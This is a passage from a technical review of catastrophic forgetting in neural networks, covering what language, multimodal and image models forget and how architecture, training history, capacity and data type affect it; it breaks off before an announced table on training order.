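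Hidekel and Raviv's kernel theory also allows for both influences. In their formula, the way a network learned the old task limits the patterns in which its old outputs can easily change, and the match between the two tasks determines which of those patterns the new training triggers. But their low-rank result is about the changes that one new task causes, so it does not explain why a matrix of many tasks should have a low rank. Jin and Ren have no theoretical explanation either.

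### Similarity is a poor guide

The new task may partly determine which passages a model forgets, but Jin and Ren found little sign in OLMo-1B that it does more harm to passages that resemble it or whose features overlap with its own. They tested four measures of similarity, and none had a correlation with forgetting stronger than 0.1 in either direction.

| Measure | Correlation with forgetting |
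|---|---|
| Shared words, with rare words counting for more | −0.049 |
| Similarity of the model's internal representations | 0.021 |
| Gradient on the passage and gradient on the new task | 0.061 |
| Gradient on the passage and actual change in the weights | −0.003 |

The last measure is the slope term from the expansion of the old loss. Its failure is consistent with the expansion, because the curvature term can dominate when a model has learned the old material well, and Jin and Ren did not measure curvature. They also compressed the gradients with a random projection to save storage, which adds some noise. Even so, a researcher could not have predicted which passages were likely to be forgotten by reading the texts or comparing their gradients.

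The patterns in the matrix are also hard to interpret. Of the four strongest patterns in OLMo-1B and the four strongest in OLMo-7B, only one was tied to a particular source of text. That pattern, in OLMo-7B, involved passages from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The model forgot these passages less after learning to summarise and more after learning certain paraphrasing tasks, for no obvious reason.

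### Predicting what a model will forget

Jin and Ren next tried to predict forgetting from the matrix alone, much as a shopping site predicts a customer's ratings from other customers' ratings. For each new task, they fine-tuned the model, measured how much it forgot 30 random upstream examples, and estimated the rest from the results for earlier tasks.

One of their tests used OLMo-7B-Instruct, a version of the model trained to follow instructions. The upstream examples were questions the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, and a question counted as forgotten if the model answered it wrong afterwards. The F1 scores below combine precision (the share of predicted cases of forgetting that happened) and recall (the share of actual cases that the method predicted). Forgetting was rare, so random guessing scores only 6.4.

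| Method | New tasks from familiar collections | New tasks from other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Additive: one score per example plus one per task | 55.8 | 43.6 |
| Average of the most similar earlier tasks | 56.9 | 44.1 |
| Matrix factorisation with five patterns | 58.2 | 42.9 |
| Comparison of the texts by a trained model | 55.5 | 43.0 |

The additive method ranks the examples in the same order for every task, yet it comes within 2.4 points of the best score. This is much better evidence that some examples are fragile than the rank-1 fit is, because differences in how harmful the tasks are could not help the method predict which questions the model would forget. For tasks from other collections, the additive method does slightly better than matrix factorisation.

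The predictions are still far from reliable. If precision and recall are equal, an F1 score of 58 means that the method misses 42% of the forgotten examples and that 42% of its predictions of forgetting are wrong.

More patterns helped little with the passages either. For OLMo-7B, going from one pattern to five cut the typical error in the predicted rise in loss by 2% on familiar kinds of task and 5% on others. Extra patterns accounted for much more of the variation in the fits, but the fits use a task's whole row, while a prediction uses only 30 measurements. An unfamiliar task may also harm passages in a way that no earlier task did, so a new task's influence can be large but hard to predict.

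Together with the image experiments, these results indicate that some examples are easily forgotten whatever task the model learns next, and that researchers can identify many of them in advance. Which examples are forgotten also depends on the new task, apparently more so in newer models, but so far researchers can mostly detect this effect only after training on that task.

In language models, random replay altered the pattern of forgetting somewhat more than a change of seed did. Forgetting with and without replay had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.94 between seeds. Jin and Ren also found that replaying the passages with the highest predicted forgetting protected other passages better than random replay. Hacohen and Tuytelaars, by contrast, got their best results when replay left out the images that were slowest to be learned. The results may differ because the network had never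 properly learned some of those images, whereas a passage whose loss rises sharply is one the model could previously predict well.

A ranking by risk also doesn't show how likely any one item is to be retained, which can depend on chance. Su and Zhang fine-tuned models repeatedly, usually 32 times, from the same starting weights on the same new facts, changing only the batch order. For the facts on which their simplified safety rule failed, the margin of the correct answer varied across runs by a median of 14.6 times the predicted amount. Jin and Ren measured each entry of their matrix in a single run, so their results would not show this variation in individual examples.

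Their separate fine-tunings also can't show whether the same examples remain fragile over a long sequence. *ForgetBench* records the data needed to check this in a table with a row for each round of testing and a column for each fact edited into the model. Researchers can then compare facts that were followed by the same number of edits, to separate a fact's own fragility from the time since the model learned it.

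### Learning order in language models

The link between learning early and forgetting late is weaker in pre-trained language models. Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 21 sets of questions, with each question reduced to two possible answers. They then continued training with the right answers replaced by random ones and recorded when the model's confidence in each correct answer fell to 60%. They trained on the correct answers again and recorded when that confidence rose back to 60%.

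The questions the model learned soonest tended to be the last it forgot. The correlation was modest but consistent across the sets. The model was relearning these answers, having already learned them once, and the correlation leaves out questions it never learned or never forgot. The contrast with the 0.995 for images is also smaller than it looks, because 0.995 is a correlation between group averages. Zhang and colleagues found no link between the model's initial confidence in an answer and whether it forgot it.

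They had more success with whole sets of questions. How much the model forgot depended more on which set they tested than on which set they had trained it to forget. After training on random answers to science questions, the model still answered other science questions well, but it did no better than guessing when judging whether one sentence follows from another. Difficulty had no consistent relation to forgetting across the sets, although when they trained on random answers from the same set as the test, accuracy stayed at 86% on an easy set of science questions and fell to 50% on a harder one. The model tended to forget less on sets whose questions produced more varied internal activations.

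Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts, was 77% after training on 100 examples and 50% after training on 1,000, though Zhang and colleagues describe the forgetting as similar. Their method trains the model on wrong answers to destroy a skill, so the results may not hold when a model forgets as a side effect of learning something useful.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, studied that more usual case. They took a version of OLMo-2-7B trained to follow instructions, fine-tuned it on chemistry texts and measured the change in loss on 50,000 of its earlier instruction examples. The model forgot an example less if the base model, before any instruction training, already predicted the response well. Among examples with the same loss just before the chemistry training, loss rose about a quarter as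 much on those the base model had predicted well as on those it had predicted poorly. The pattern also held among examples from the same source.

A low loss in the base model could just mean that a response is predictable, so Feng and colleagues also controlled the exposure directly. They trained models with 135 million weights on general web text, then on texts about music and finally on chemistry. Some models also saw some or all of the music texts during the first stage. All the models had nearly the same loss on music after the second stage, but those with more early exposure forgot less during the third. Seeing the texts more often does not fully explain this, because when every model saw each music text exactly once, moving more of them to the first stage still gave a better score at the end, despite a worse one straight after the second stage. Early exposure usually helped models with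 a billion weights too, though in one training sequence it did not noticeably improve the trade-off between keeping the earlier skill and learning the new one.

How fragile an example is therefore depends on the model's training history as well as on the example itself, and two models that perform equally well may later forget different things. The fourfold difference in OLMo-2-7B may have another cause, however. If two examples have the same loss after instruction training but one was unfamiliar before it, the model must have improved more on the unfamiliar one during that training, and so had a larger learning gain to lose. Dividing the amount forgotten on each example by its learning gain would show whether familiar material is more durable or only had less to lose.

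## The same training in different architectures

Feng and colleagues varied a model's training history and kept its architecture the same. Other researchers have given the same training to networks with different architectures, meaning different arrangements of layers and weights. Architecture can affect how much a model forgets, what it forgets, or both. If one architecture loses half as much as another on every task, they differ only in how much they forget. Architectures can also differ in what they forget, with one losing mainly task A and another mainly task B, as in the three invented networks that learned task C.

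### Four models that share weights to different degrees

The most detailed comparison uses unified multimodal models, which can both answer questions about images and generate images. Wei, Munir and Marculescu (2025), in *Mitigating Intra- and Inter-modal Forgetting in Continual Learning of Unified Multimodal Models*, showed that training such a model in one modality can damage its abilities in another, and they attributed the damage to conflicting gradients. They tested a single architecture, in which both modalities share all the weights. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities*, extended the work to four models, listed here from most to least sharing:

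- Chameleon handles text and images with a single transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and generates both one token at a time.
- OmniDiffusion also has a single shared transformer, but it generates an image by filling in masked parts over several steps.
- JanusPro has one visual encoder for understanding images and another for generating them, and both feed a shared transformer.
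- BAGEL has separate sets of layers, called experts, for understanding and generation. They interact only through attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different tokens.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned each model with low-rank adapters on seven understanding tasks in a fixed order. One task was captioning images, and the other six were answering questions about finance, science, medicine, satellite and aerial images, driving, and text in images.

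| Model | Average score on the six question tasks before training | Learning rate | Backward transfer, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 26% | 0.0001 | −10.4 |
| OmniDiffusion | 30% | 0.00002 | −7.2 |
| JanusPro | 41% | 0.0002 | −10.1 |
| BAGEL | 60% | 0.00002 | −4.7 |

Models that shared more between image understanding and image generation did not consistently forget more. JanusPro forgot about as much as Chameleon despite its separate encoders, and OmniDiffusion forgot less than JanusPro despite sharing more. This makes sense because all seven tasks train the understanding side of every model, so separating out image generation does not separate tasks such as medicine and driving from each other.

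### The largest gains and the largest losses

Wang and colleagues found that a model later lost the most on the tasks where it had improved the most. Chameleon's scores on medicine, aerial images and driving each rose by about 45 points when it trained on them, then fell by 11.5 to 18.3 points during later tasks. If the backward transfer of −10.4 is an average over the six tasks before the last, Chameleon lost about 62 points in total, and these three tasks account for roughly 66% to 77% of that loss. The other three would then have lost an average of 5 to 7 points each, although Wang and colleagues describe them as nearly retained.

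Their appendix is inconsistent with the main text about which tasks suffered. The appendix lists captioning, reading text in images and driving as the early tasks on which Chameleon declined significantly, but the main text puts reading text after six other tasks, which would make it the last. The scores fit the main text better on the size of the losses. Chameleon scored only 7.5% on reading text just after training on it, less than the 10.4% it scored before any training, so it can't have lost more than 7.5 points there. Losses on captioning are harder to compare with those on other tasks because the captioning score measures how well the objects and relations in a caption match those in reference captions, rather than accuracy. The backward transfer figures nevertheless average the two kinds of score.

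JanusPro gained 1.6 points on its least improved task and then lost 0.1, or 6% of the gain. On its most improved task, it gained 45.8 points and lost 17.3, or 38%. A larger gain leaves more to lose, but that explains only part of the difference, because on its own it would make the share lost about the same for every task. Chameleon lost between about a quarter and two fifths of its gain on its three most improved tasks.

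The gain is so small that the 6% is unreliable, since a final score one point lower would have made it 69%. Random error alone can also make large gains go with large losses, because the score just after learning is used to calculate both. If that score is too high, both look larger. An error of a point or two can't produce a difference of 17 points, so the relation between gain and loss in points is fairly secure. The rise in the share lost needs checking on all the tasks.

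If the share does rise, familiarity with the task is a plausible reason. A model that already does well on a task before fine-tuning relies mostly on what it learned in pre-training, and Feng and colleagues found that language models forget less of what the base model already predicted well. A gain of 45 points comes almost entirely from recent changes to the adapter, and later tasks keep changing the same weights. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model first forgets what it learned in post-training. Even so, Chameleon kept most of its gain on the three tasks it forgot most.

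### Damage from one modality to another

Sharing matters much more when a model is trained in one modality and tested in the other. Wang and colleagues used DreamBooth, which updates a model's weights, to teach the models to draw particular subjects from 6 to 10 reference images each. They tested how this affected understanding, and how training on the seven understanding tasks affected image generation. The image scores below measure how well a picture fits its description, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ordinary images are those that do not involve a newly taught subject.

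| Model | Understanding scores after image training | Images of taught subjects after understanding training | Ordinary images after understanding training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | −3.6 | −16.5 | −5.8 |
| OmniDiffusion | −2.4 | −10.0 | −1.0 |
| JanusPro | about 0 | −4.5 | within 0.2 of zero |
| BAGEL | 0 | within 0.3 of zero | within 0.2 of zero |

In every column, the damage shrinks as the two modalities share less. BAGEL's understanding was certain not to change, because image training changed only weights that the model does not use for understanding.

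JanusPro's zero, on the other hand, is an average of gains and losses. Its scores rose by an average of 2.0 points on medicine, 1.4 on aerial images and 0.9 on finance, but fell by 2.4 on driving. Anyone using the model for driving would have noticed that loss, even though it doesn't show in the overall average.

The training settings differed between models, but the differences mostly strengthen the evidence that architecture affects forgetting. In the image training, Chameleon, OmniDiffusion and JanusPro all had their adapters in the shared transformer, with 37 to 43 million weights per model. Chameleon trained for 100 steps on each subject, compared with 800 and 1,000 for the other two, and its learning rate was at most three times theirs. Its weights therefore probably moved less, yet its understanding suffered most. JanusPro's learning rate was ten times OmniDiffusion's, yet it lost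 less than half as much on images of taught subjects. However, only three subjects were used for Chameleon and JanusPro, compared with 19 for OmniDiffusion and BAGEL.

Forgetting also depends on where a model stores a subject. In a second method, Wang and colleagues froze the model and trained only 16 artificial input tokens to represent each subject. Later training on understanding tasks then hardly affected Chameleon's pictures, and all four of its image scores rose slightly. The architecture and the later training were the same as before, so the heavy loss with DreamBooth depended on storing the subject in weights that the later tasks changed.

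### A collapse in all four architectures

In every architecture tested, models got worse at earlier subjects as they learned new ones. Wang and colleagues used DreamBooth to teach each model 19 subjects in a row through a single adapter, and tracked the quality of its pictures of the first subject. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Model | Fit to the description | Visual quality | Likeness to the subject |
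|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 0.46 → 0.06 | 0.68 → 0.06 | 0.80 → 0.51 |
| OmniDiffusion | 0.33 → 0.05 | 0.50 → 0.07 | 0.59 → 0.36 |
| JanusPro | 0.58 → 0.06 | 0.67 → 0.07 | 0.74 → 0.23 |
| BAGEL | 0.81 → 0.09 | 0.86 → 0.49 | 0.71 → 0.23 |

The fit to the description fell by 84% to 90% in every model. BAGEL's separate experts had kept understanding training away from image generation, but all 19 subjects were trained in the same generation expert. Having separate experts therefore does not protect tasks that are trained in the same expert.

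The other two scores show that the models differed in what they lost. BAGEL still produced fairly good pictures, but no longer of the right subject. Likeness fell by more than two thirds in JanusPro and BAGEL, the two models with more separation, and by less than 40% in the other two.

The apparent size of the collapse depends on how the match between picture and text is measured. In Chameleon, the fit in the table fell by 87%, but a second measure, based on the similarity of image and text representations, fell only from 0.21 to 0.18. The results also cover only the first subject, so we can't tell whether the models lost the later subjects evenly, and the published pictures show a different first subject for each model.

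### Is architecture the cause?

For the seven understanding tasks, differences in learning rate explain the ranking at least as well as differences in architecture. JanusPro and Chameleon forgot the most, and their learning rates were five to ten times those of OmniDiffusion and BAGEL.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pre-trained small language models on English until all had the same loss, then fine-tuned them at different learning rates until they had the same loss on Spanish. Models fine-tuned at lower rates forgot less English, although below a certain point, lowering the rate only slowed training. Because the architecture, starting loss and amount of new learning were all equal, the difference in forgetting must come from how the models were trained.

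Wang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate for each model, and argue that the remaining differences therefore reflect architecture. But one model's best learning rate may cause more forgetting than another's, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of parameter sharing. It is still useful for choosing among these four models when each is tuned as well as possible.

Only OmniDiffusion and BAGEL had the same learning rate, and BAGEL forgot 2.5 points less. However, its adapters had twice the rank and covered the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, as well as the attention layers.

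Even within one architecture, how much a network forgets can depend heavily on which weights are trained. In *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt* (2026), a network learned to outline structures in one set of gynaecological scans and then trained on a second set. As the researchers enlarged the part of the network they trained on the second set, forgetting of the first rose from 0.018 to 0.271 and then to 0.632. The average distance the trained weights moved varied much less, from 0.0043 to 0.0056 across all settings. Someone comparing architectures can easily mistake an effect of adapter placement for an effect of design.

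BAGEL also had less room to improve, because it began with an average score of 60% on the question tasks, twice OmniDiffusion's. If large gains lead to large losses, a model that starts out strong will forget less whatever its architecture. A comparison at equal learning gains would remove this advantage, but Wang and colleagues do not report one.

Finally, the models were trained on the tasks in only one order, and at least one task had large temporary effects. After JanusPro trained on captioning, its score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding that was not part of the training, was 17.5%, compared with 84.8% before any training. The score recovered to within 0.6% of its peak during the later tasks, but if captioning had come last, JanusPro would have appeared to have lost most of its general ability to understand images. Wang and colleagues suspect that captioning made JanusPro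 worse at following instructions. Chameleon's score fell from 37.6% to 20.7% after captioning, then rose to 63.4% by the end, while BAGEL's stayed flat.

### State-space models and mixtures of experts

Some recent studies compare broader families of architecture, such as transformers and state-space models. A transformer uses attention to look back at earlier tokens, whereas a state-space model such as Mamba updates a running summary of the text. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (Abbes, Islah and colleagues, 2026) measures two properties of each layer in both kinds of model. Necessity is how much the loss rises when the model skips the layer, and plasticity is how much the layer's weights change in fine-tuning.

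In every transformer tested with up to 14 billion weights, the early layers were the most necessary and the late layers changed the most. In the Mamba-style models, the most necessary layers overlapped with those that changed the most. The contrast also appeared within a single hybrid model, Zamba2. Its attention blocks made up 17% of the layers but accounted for 36% of the adapter's total change, and skipping them caused only 10% of the total rise in loss. In two larger transformers, with 32 and 70 billion weights, the tendency for more necessary layers to change less nearly disappeared.

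Abbes and colleagues then fine-tuned models on one task and then another, training the same six layers both times. In transformers, performance on the first task fell significantly more when those were the six most plastic layers than when they were the six least plastic (p < 0.001, from 66 pairs of runs). In Mamba-style models, they found no significant difference (p = 0.45, from 54 pairs). They attribute the transformer result to successive tasks changing the same few late layers and partly overwriting one another. This agrees with Ramasesh and colleagues' finding that the layers nearest the output are the most responsible for forgetting in image networks.

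Showing that the two families differ would take a direct test of the difference, because a significant result in one and a non-significant result in the other do not prove it. The most plastic layers may also have learned the first task better and so had more to lose. Comparing how much was forgotten with how much was first learned would settle this.

Mixture-of-experts models still forget a lot, even though their design should confine the damage. A router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts, so an update for a new task should mostly leave the other experts unchanged. In *Multi-Head Attention as a Source of Catastrophic Forgetting in MoE Transformers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one such model, based on Qwen3-0.6B, on eight tasks and measured a backward transfer of −11.2 points, although the model used its experts evenly.

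They blame the information that the router receives. Attention combines many features of a token, such as its subject area, position and frequency, into one vector before the router acts on it. Tokens with quite different combinations of features can therefore go to the same expert. For each route through the model, Chen and colleagues computed

effective number of combinations = 1 / Σp²

where p is the share of the route's old-task tokens that have a given combination. This is the same kind of index as the effective number of forgotten tasks. Different combinations also pulled the weights in almost unrelated directions, so an update that suits one is unlikely to protect the others.

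Routes with more combinations had larger rises in loss on the old tasks, which indicates which of a model's old tokens are most at risk. This is only a correlation, and crowded routes may differ from others in other ways. For a more direct test, Chen and colleagues split the vector into parts and routed each part separately. The loss in backward transfer fell from 11.2 to 4.5 points in the small model but only from 5.5 to 5.1 in one based on Qwen3-8B, so mixing features may matter less in larger models.

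These experiments compare two kinds of routing, but they don't compare either with a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) mentions an earlier modular language model that forgot less than a dense one. It also cites a finding that routing in standard mixture-of-experts models changes little during continued pre-training. If that holds for fine-tuning too, most forgetting comes from changes inside the experts and the shared layers rather than from tokens being sent to the wrong experts.

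### Size and spare capacity

In 2022, Mirzadeh and colleagues had already reported that wider networks forget less, and Ramasesh and colleagues had reported the same for larger pre-trained networks. Marek and colleagues' experiments help explain why. Using earlier work, the researchers estimate that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per weight, so one with 6 million weights can hold roughly 1.5 to 3 megabytes. If pre-training has nearly filled that capacity, new material has to replace old material.

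To test this, they pre-trained models of that size on different amounts of English text, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a penalty of varying strength for changing their predictions on English text. A model pre-trained on 20 tokens per weight could improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pre-trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target for Spanish but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the models with little spare capacity kept more of their English but never reached the Spanish target.

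In a second test, Marek and colleagues compared models of different sizes with the same pre-training loss, and the larger models forgot less. This test is better evidence for an effect of size than a comparison of released models, because it holds both the old ability and the new learning constant. The penalty still affected forgetting much more than size did.

The result is consistent with van de Ven and colleagues' point that networks forget tasks they have the capacity to learn together. It also shows that a network with little capacity left will forget even when the training protects its old answers.

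Larger models also forget. *Forget About It* (2025) reports forgetting in models with 3 billion and 11 billion weights after sequential fine-tuning on instructions. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the ordinary mixture-of-experts model lost about half as much at 8 billion weights as at 0.6 billion. The larger model also performed better overall, however, so the two did not start from equal abilities.

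In *The Effect of Architecture During Continual Learning*, Hahn and Raghavan (2026) argue from theory that a fixed architecture must eventually fail if the data keeps changing, however well training adjusts the weights. Their method therefore changes the number of units between tasks and transfers the old weights to the new network. Marek and colleagues succeeded with a fixed architecture on a few tasks at most, so their results don't test this claim about long sequences.

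### A definition without an old task

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, reach a seemingly opposite result about architecture, but they define forgetting differently. They start from the idea that a network learns nothing new from its own predictions. If it trains on them, its predictions should on average stay the same, and any systematic change means that the update has destroyed information. They call the size of this change the propensity to forget:

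Γ_k = D(q ‖ q*_k)

Here q is the network's current distribution of predictions, q*_k is the average distribution after k training steps on labels drawn from its own predictions, and D measures how far apart the two are. To estimate Γ_k, Sanati and colleagues make many copies of the network, train each separately on its own labels, and average the copies' predictions. They prove that a learner using exact Bayesian inference has a propensity of zero. Networks trained by gradient descent have a nonzero propensity, even when the data never changes.

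On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network and a ResNet had a much higher propensity to forget than logistic regression and a simple multi-layer network. The ResNet had the highest propensity, and it and the convolutional network also classified images best. In small networks fitted to 40 data points, the propensity rose with the number of weights until that number roughly matched the complexity of the problem, then fell as the networks grew larger.

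The fall in the largest networks agrees with the other work on size. The measure describes how unstable a network's predictions are under its own updates. The CIFAR-10 experiment had no second task, so its ranking does not show that a ResNet would lose more of an old task than logistic regression would. In a toy problem with two tasks, the measure did rise sharply when the second task began, so it is somewhat related to forgetting in the usual sense. It is a single number for the whole network, so it does not show which tasks or examples are forgotten.

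### Same losses or different ones

Most comparisons of architectures report only how much each model forgets. *Mixture of Chapters* (2026) compares a dense transformer with one that has an added bank of trainable memory, using the same amount of computation to pre-train each. After instruction tuning, the dense model had lost 0.99 points on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 6.69 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. The model with memory had lost 0.35 and 2.68. ARC-Challenge accounted for 87% of the combined loss in the dense model and 88% in the model with memory, so the memory made the losses smaller but left their distribution almost unchanged.

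This evidence is weak because there were only two tests and both models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. The dense model's 6.69 points on the science questions were nearly all of its score above chance.

Whether one architecture forgets less than another may depend on the data. *PatchAdaNet* (2026) compares a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters, with a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them through attention. For each stage, it reports the largest drop on any earlier task. On CIFAR-100, the drops were mostly 20 to 45 points for the transformer and 30 to 60 for the convolutional network. On miniImageNet, another set of photographs, neither had a lasting advantage. Because the task with the largest drop can change from stage to stage, these figures don't show whether the two networks forgot the same tasks.

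In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) directly studied which data is forgotten, though within a single task. They fine-tuned a convolutional network, ResNet-18, and a vision transformer, DeiT-Small, on retinal scans and bird photographs. After each pass through the training images, they recorded which ones the network classified correctly, and used these records to compute a fragility score for every image. They trained each network ten times on the same images, changing only the random seed, and compared how the images ranked by fragility across runs.

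| Rank correlation of fragility | Two runs of ResNet-18 | Two runs of DeiT-Small | One run of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal scans | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Birds | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

Two runs of the same architecture agreed more than runs of different architectures did. Without the repeated runs, a correlation of 0.30 could mean either that the architectures have very different weak points or merely that the scores are noisy.

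The repeated runs also allow a rough correction for noise. If both architectures had the same underlying ranking of the retinal scans, noise would still limit the correlation between their measured rankings to about √(0.45 × 0.59), or 0.51. The observed correlation of 0.30 is about 58% of that. For the birds, the limit is about 0.40 and the observed correlation is just under half of it. The two architectures therefore have a good deal in common, but each has some weak points of its own.

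The two networks were more alike at the extremes. The tenth of retinal scans that were most fragile in one network overlapped with the most fragile tenth in the other 5.6 times as much as chance would produce. Both networks also did worst on the same disease, retinal vein occlusion. ResNet-18 never forgot 34% of those scans after learning them, and DeiT-Small never forgot 42%. They differed much more on age-related macular degeneration, where the figures were 58% and 87%.

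The transformer usually trained for fewer passes over the data, which gave it fewer chances to forget. When Daga and Ramu cut all the runs to the same length, the gap between same-architecture and cross-architecture agreement remained. On the bird data, the transformer also used smaller batches, and they could not rule out that this affected the results. ResNet-18's normalisation layers add further noise because they use running averages that lag behind the current weights. Daga and Ramu tested only one network of each type, so the results may not hold for other pairs.

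Daga and Ramu stress that their experiment involved no sequential training. They counted forgetting events, as Toneva and colleagues define them, while each network kept training on the same images. Most of these losses were brief, with a 47% to 70% chance of recovery at each pass. The study is therefore only an analogy for what happens when training moves on to a new task. A direct test would train several copies of each architecture on the same second task and compare which old images each copy forgot.

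Among the studies with a real second task, Wang and colleagues' cross-modal results are the clearest example of architectures differing in what they forget. Understanding training damaged image generation in Chameleon and left it almost untouched in BAGEL, although both models forgot some of their earlier understanding tasks. Within those understanding tasks, the evidence points more to a difference in how much the models forget. In both Chameleon and JanusPro, the heaviest losses fell on the tasks with the largest gains. These were probably much the same tasks in both models, because medicine, aerial images and driving were also JanusPro's three weakest question tasks before training. Marek and colleagues' results on capacity show only how much is forgotten, since they measure a single average loss on the old text. Abbes and colleagues and Chen and colleagues locate forgetting in particular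 layers and routes, but they have not shown that a different architecture would make a model forget different tasks.

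## How the type of data changes what is lost

What a model forgets depends on the data as well as the architecture. To test whether some kinds of material are easier to forget, researchers keep the model fixed and vary what it learns. This comparison is difficult because different kinds of data usually also differ in how well the model learned them, when it learned them and how closely they resemble what it learns next.

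### Music by sound and by text

Liu and colleagues tried to remove most of these differences by keeping the content the same. They used audio-language models, which accept recordings as well as text. Such a model can answer a question about the mood of a piano piece after hearing the piece or after reading a description of it. The experiment had three phases:

- In phase 0, they tested the original model on 500 questions, once with the recording in the prompt and once with the description.
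- In phase 1, they fine-tuned it on 6,750 questions with recordings and 6,750 with descriptions, all with correct answers, plus 1,500 general instructions.
- In phase 2, they fine-tuned it on 12,000 questions of each kind with wrong answers. Each wrong answer came from the same category as the right one, such as a different genre, and was the same for the recording and the description.

The clips in the 500 test questions did not appear in training.

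Liu and colleagues set four conditions for a fair comparison. Both routes must lead to the same answer, and the later training must put equal pressure on both. The description must not reveal the answer, so they removed the question that each description came from and two other groups of questions that overlapped heavily with the descriptions. The model must also learn equally well by both routes, or the analysis must correct for the difference.

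The scores below measure how close in meaning the model's answer is to the correct one, with 1 for a perfect match. Each final score is the score after phase 1 minus the drop during phase 2.

| Model | After phase 1 (sound / text) | Lost in phase 2 (sound / text) | Gap in loss | Final score (sound / text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.719 / 0.773 | 0.235 / 0.289 | 0.054 | 0.484 / 0.484 |
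| SALMONN | 0.746 / 0.790 | 0.232 / 0.276 | 0.044 | 0.514 / 0.514 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.692 / 0.795 | 0.175 / 0.281 | 0.106 | 0.517 / 0.514 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.749 / 0.777 | 0.242 / 0.271 | 0.029 | 0.507 / 0.506 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that models forget what they know through text more easily than what they know through sound. The gap is statistically significant in all four models, and three runs of Qwen2-Audio gave almost the same value. But text scores fell further because they started higher, and both text and sound ended with nearly identical low scores.

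Their correction for the learning gain does not solve this problem, because it does not remove the difference in starting scores. In Qwen2-Audio, text scored higher than sound before phase 1 (0.715 against 0.643) and gained slightly less during it (0.057 against 0.075). The losses in phase 2 were three to five times as large as these gains, so the model mostly lost abilities it had before the experiment began.

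A second measure better supports a real difference between the routes. In Qwen2-Audio, the average log-probability of the correct answer fell by about 0.78 for text and 0.47 for sound, and it also fell more for text in the other three models. Liu and colleagues don't report the starting log-probabilities for the two routes, so we can't check whether a higher starting value explains this gap too.

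They then ran six controls on Qwen2-Audio, each testing a possible cause of the gap. The projector in the table is the part of the model that converts sound into inputs for the language model.

| Possible cause | Test | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 overwrites text directly | Wrong answers only with recordings | 0.032 |
| | Wrong answers only with descriptions | 0.071 |
| The projector shields sound | Add random noise to the projector's weights | 0.055 to 0.059 |
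| The new answers contradict the old ones | Train on correct emotion labels for speech instead | 0.050 and 0.058 |
| Sound passes through more processing steps | Compare written descriptions with the same ones read aloud | 0.010 |
| | Compare text with and without an extra layer | 0.002 |
| Certain layers change more for text | Freeze layers 0–8 | 0.064 |
| | Freeze layers 10–29 | 0.057 |
| The model lacks rehearsal | Replay 5% or 10% of earlier data | 0.051 to 0.062 |

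Because the gap persisted in most of these tests, Liu and colleagues attribute it to the way the models represent the two kinds of input. A simpler explanation is that most of the tests did not remove text's initial lead of 0.054, so the gap stayed close to that size. After the emotion training, for example, the two routes again ended within 0.005 of each other, and the gap in log-probability disappeared. Only the two tests of extra processing steps began with equal scores, and neither found a significant gap in the answers.

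The tests with one-sided overwriting are more informative when we compare final scores. When the model was trained on wrong answers only for recordings, it ended at about 0.49 by sound and 0.51 by text. When the wrong answers were only for descriptions, it ended at about 0.49 by sound and 0.48 by text. In each test, the model scored lower on the type of input that had been given wrong answers, which we would expect even if neither type were more fragile.

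The controls also don't show how closely the test descriptions resemble the descriptions used for overwriting. Short written descriptions of music may well be more alike than recordings are. If so, under the kernel view, wrong answers for some descriptions should spread more readily to others. Liu and colleagues found no relation between the gap and how much the descriptions overlapped with the answers, but they did not compare the test descriptions with the training descriptions. Questions about what a clip sounds like made up a fifth of the test but accounted for about 60% of the gap, which suggests that something about those questions matters as well as the route.

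The experiment also probably doesn't measure how well a model remembers facts. The test clips are new, and the prompt includes the recording or description, so the model only has to interpret its input. The same model was also trained on both recordings and descriptions. The experiment therefore compares two ways of asking a question, and it can't show that facts learned from recordings outlast facts learned from descriptions.

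### Text domains

Source code may be easier to forget than prose, but the evidence is thin. In *The Art of Not Forgetting*, Atmuri and Bhogarajula (2026) trained a small model on 15 bodies of text in turn, including Wikipedia, the source code of the Python interpreter CPython, Shakespeare, the King James Bible, Reuters news and, last, Hindi. They measured performance in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of a text using the model's predictions, so lower is better.

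Atmuri and Bhogarajula conclude that the model retained CPython worst from the fact that it consistently had the highest bits per byte. But forgetting is the rise in bits per byte after later training. A text that goes from 2.5 to 3.0 has been forgotten more than one that goes from 4.0 to 4.1, even though its final score is better. The paper doesn't give the rise for each domain, so CPython may have been hard to predict from the start.

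A rise in bits per byte is hard to compare across domains because a byte holds different amounts of text in different languages. In UTF-8, the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte, while a Hindi letter takes three, the first of which is almost always the same. A rise of 0.2 bits per byte is therefore 0.2 bits per letter in English and 0.6 in Hindi. Dividing each rise by the learning gain would make the rises easier to compare.

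Another possible explanation is that CPython came second, so 13 other domains followed it. Lodash, a JavaScript library also in the sequence, did not stand out, but it came later, so the model had less time to forget it.

To test the effect of order, Atmuri and Bhogarajula trained the model on five of the domains in three orders:

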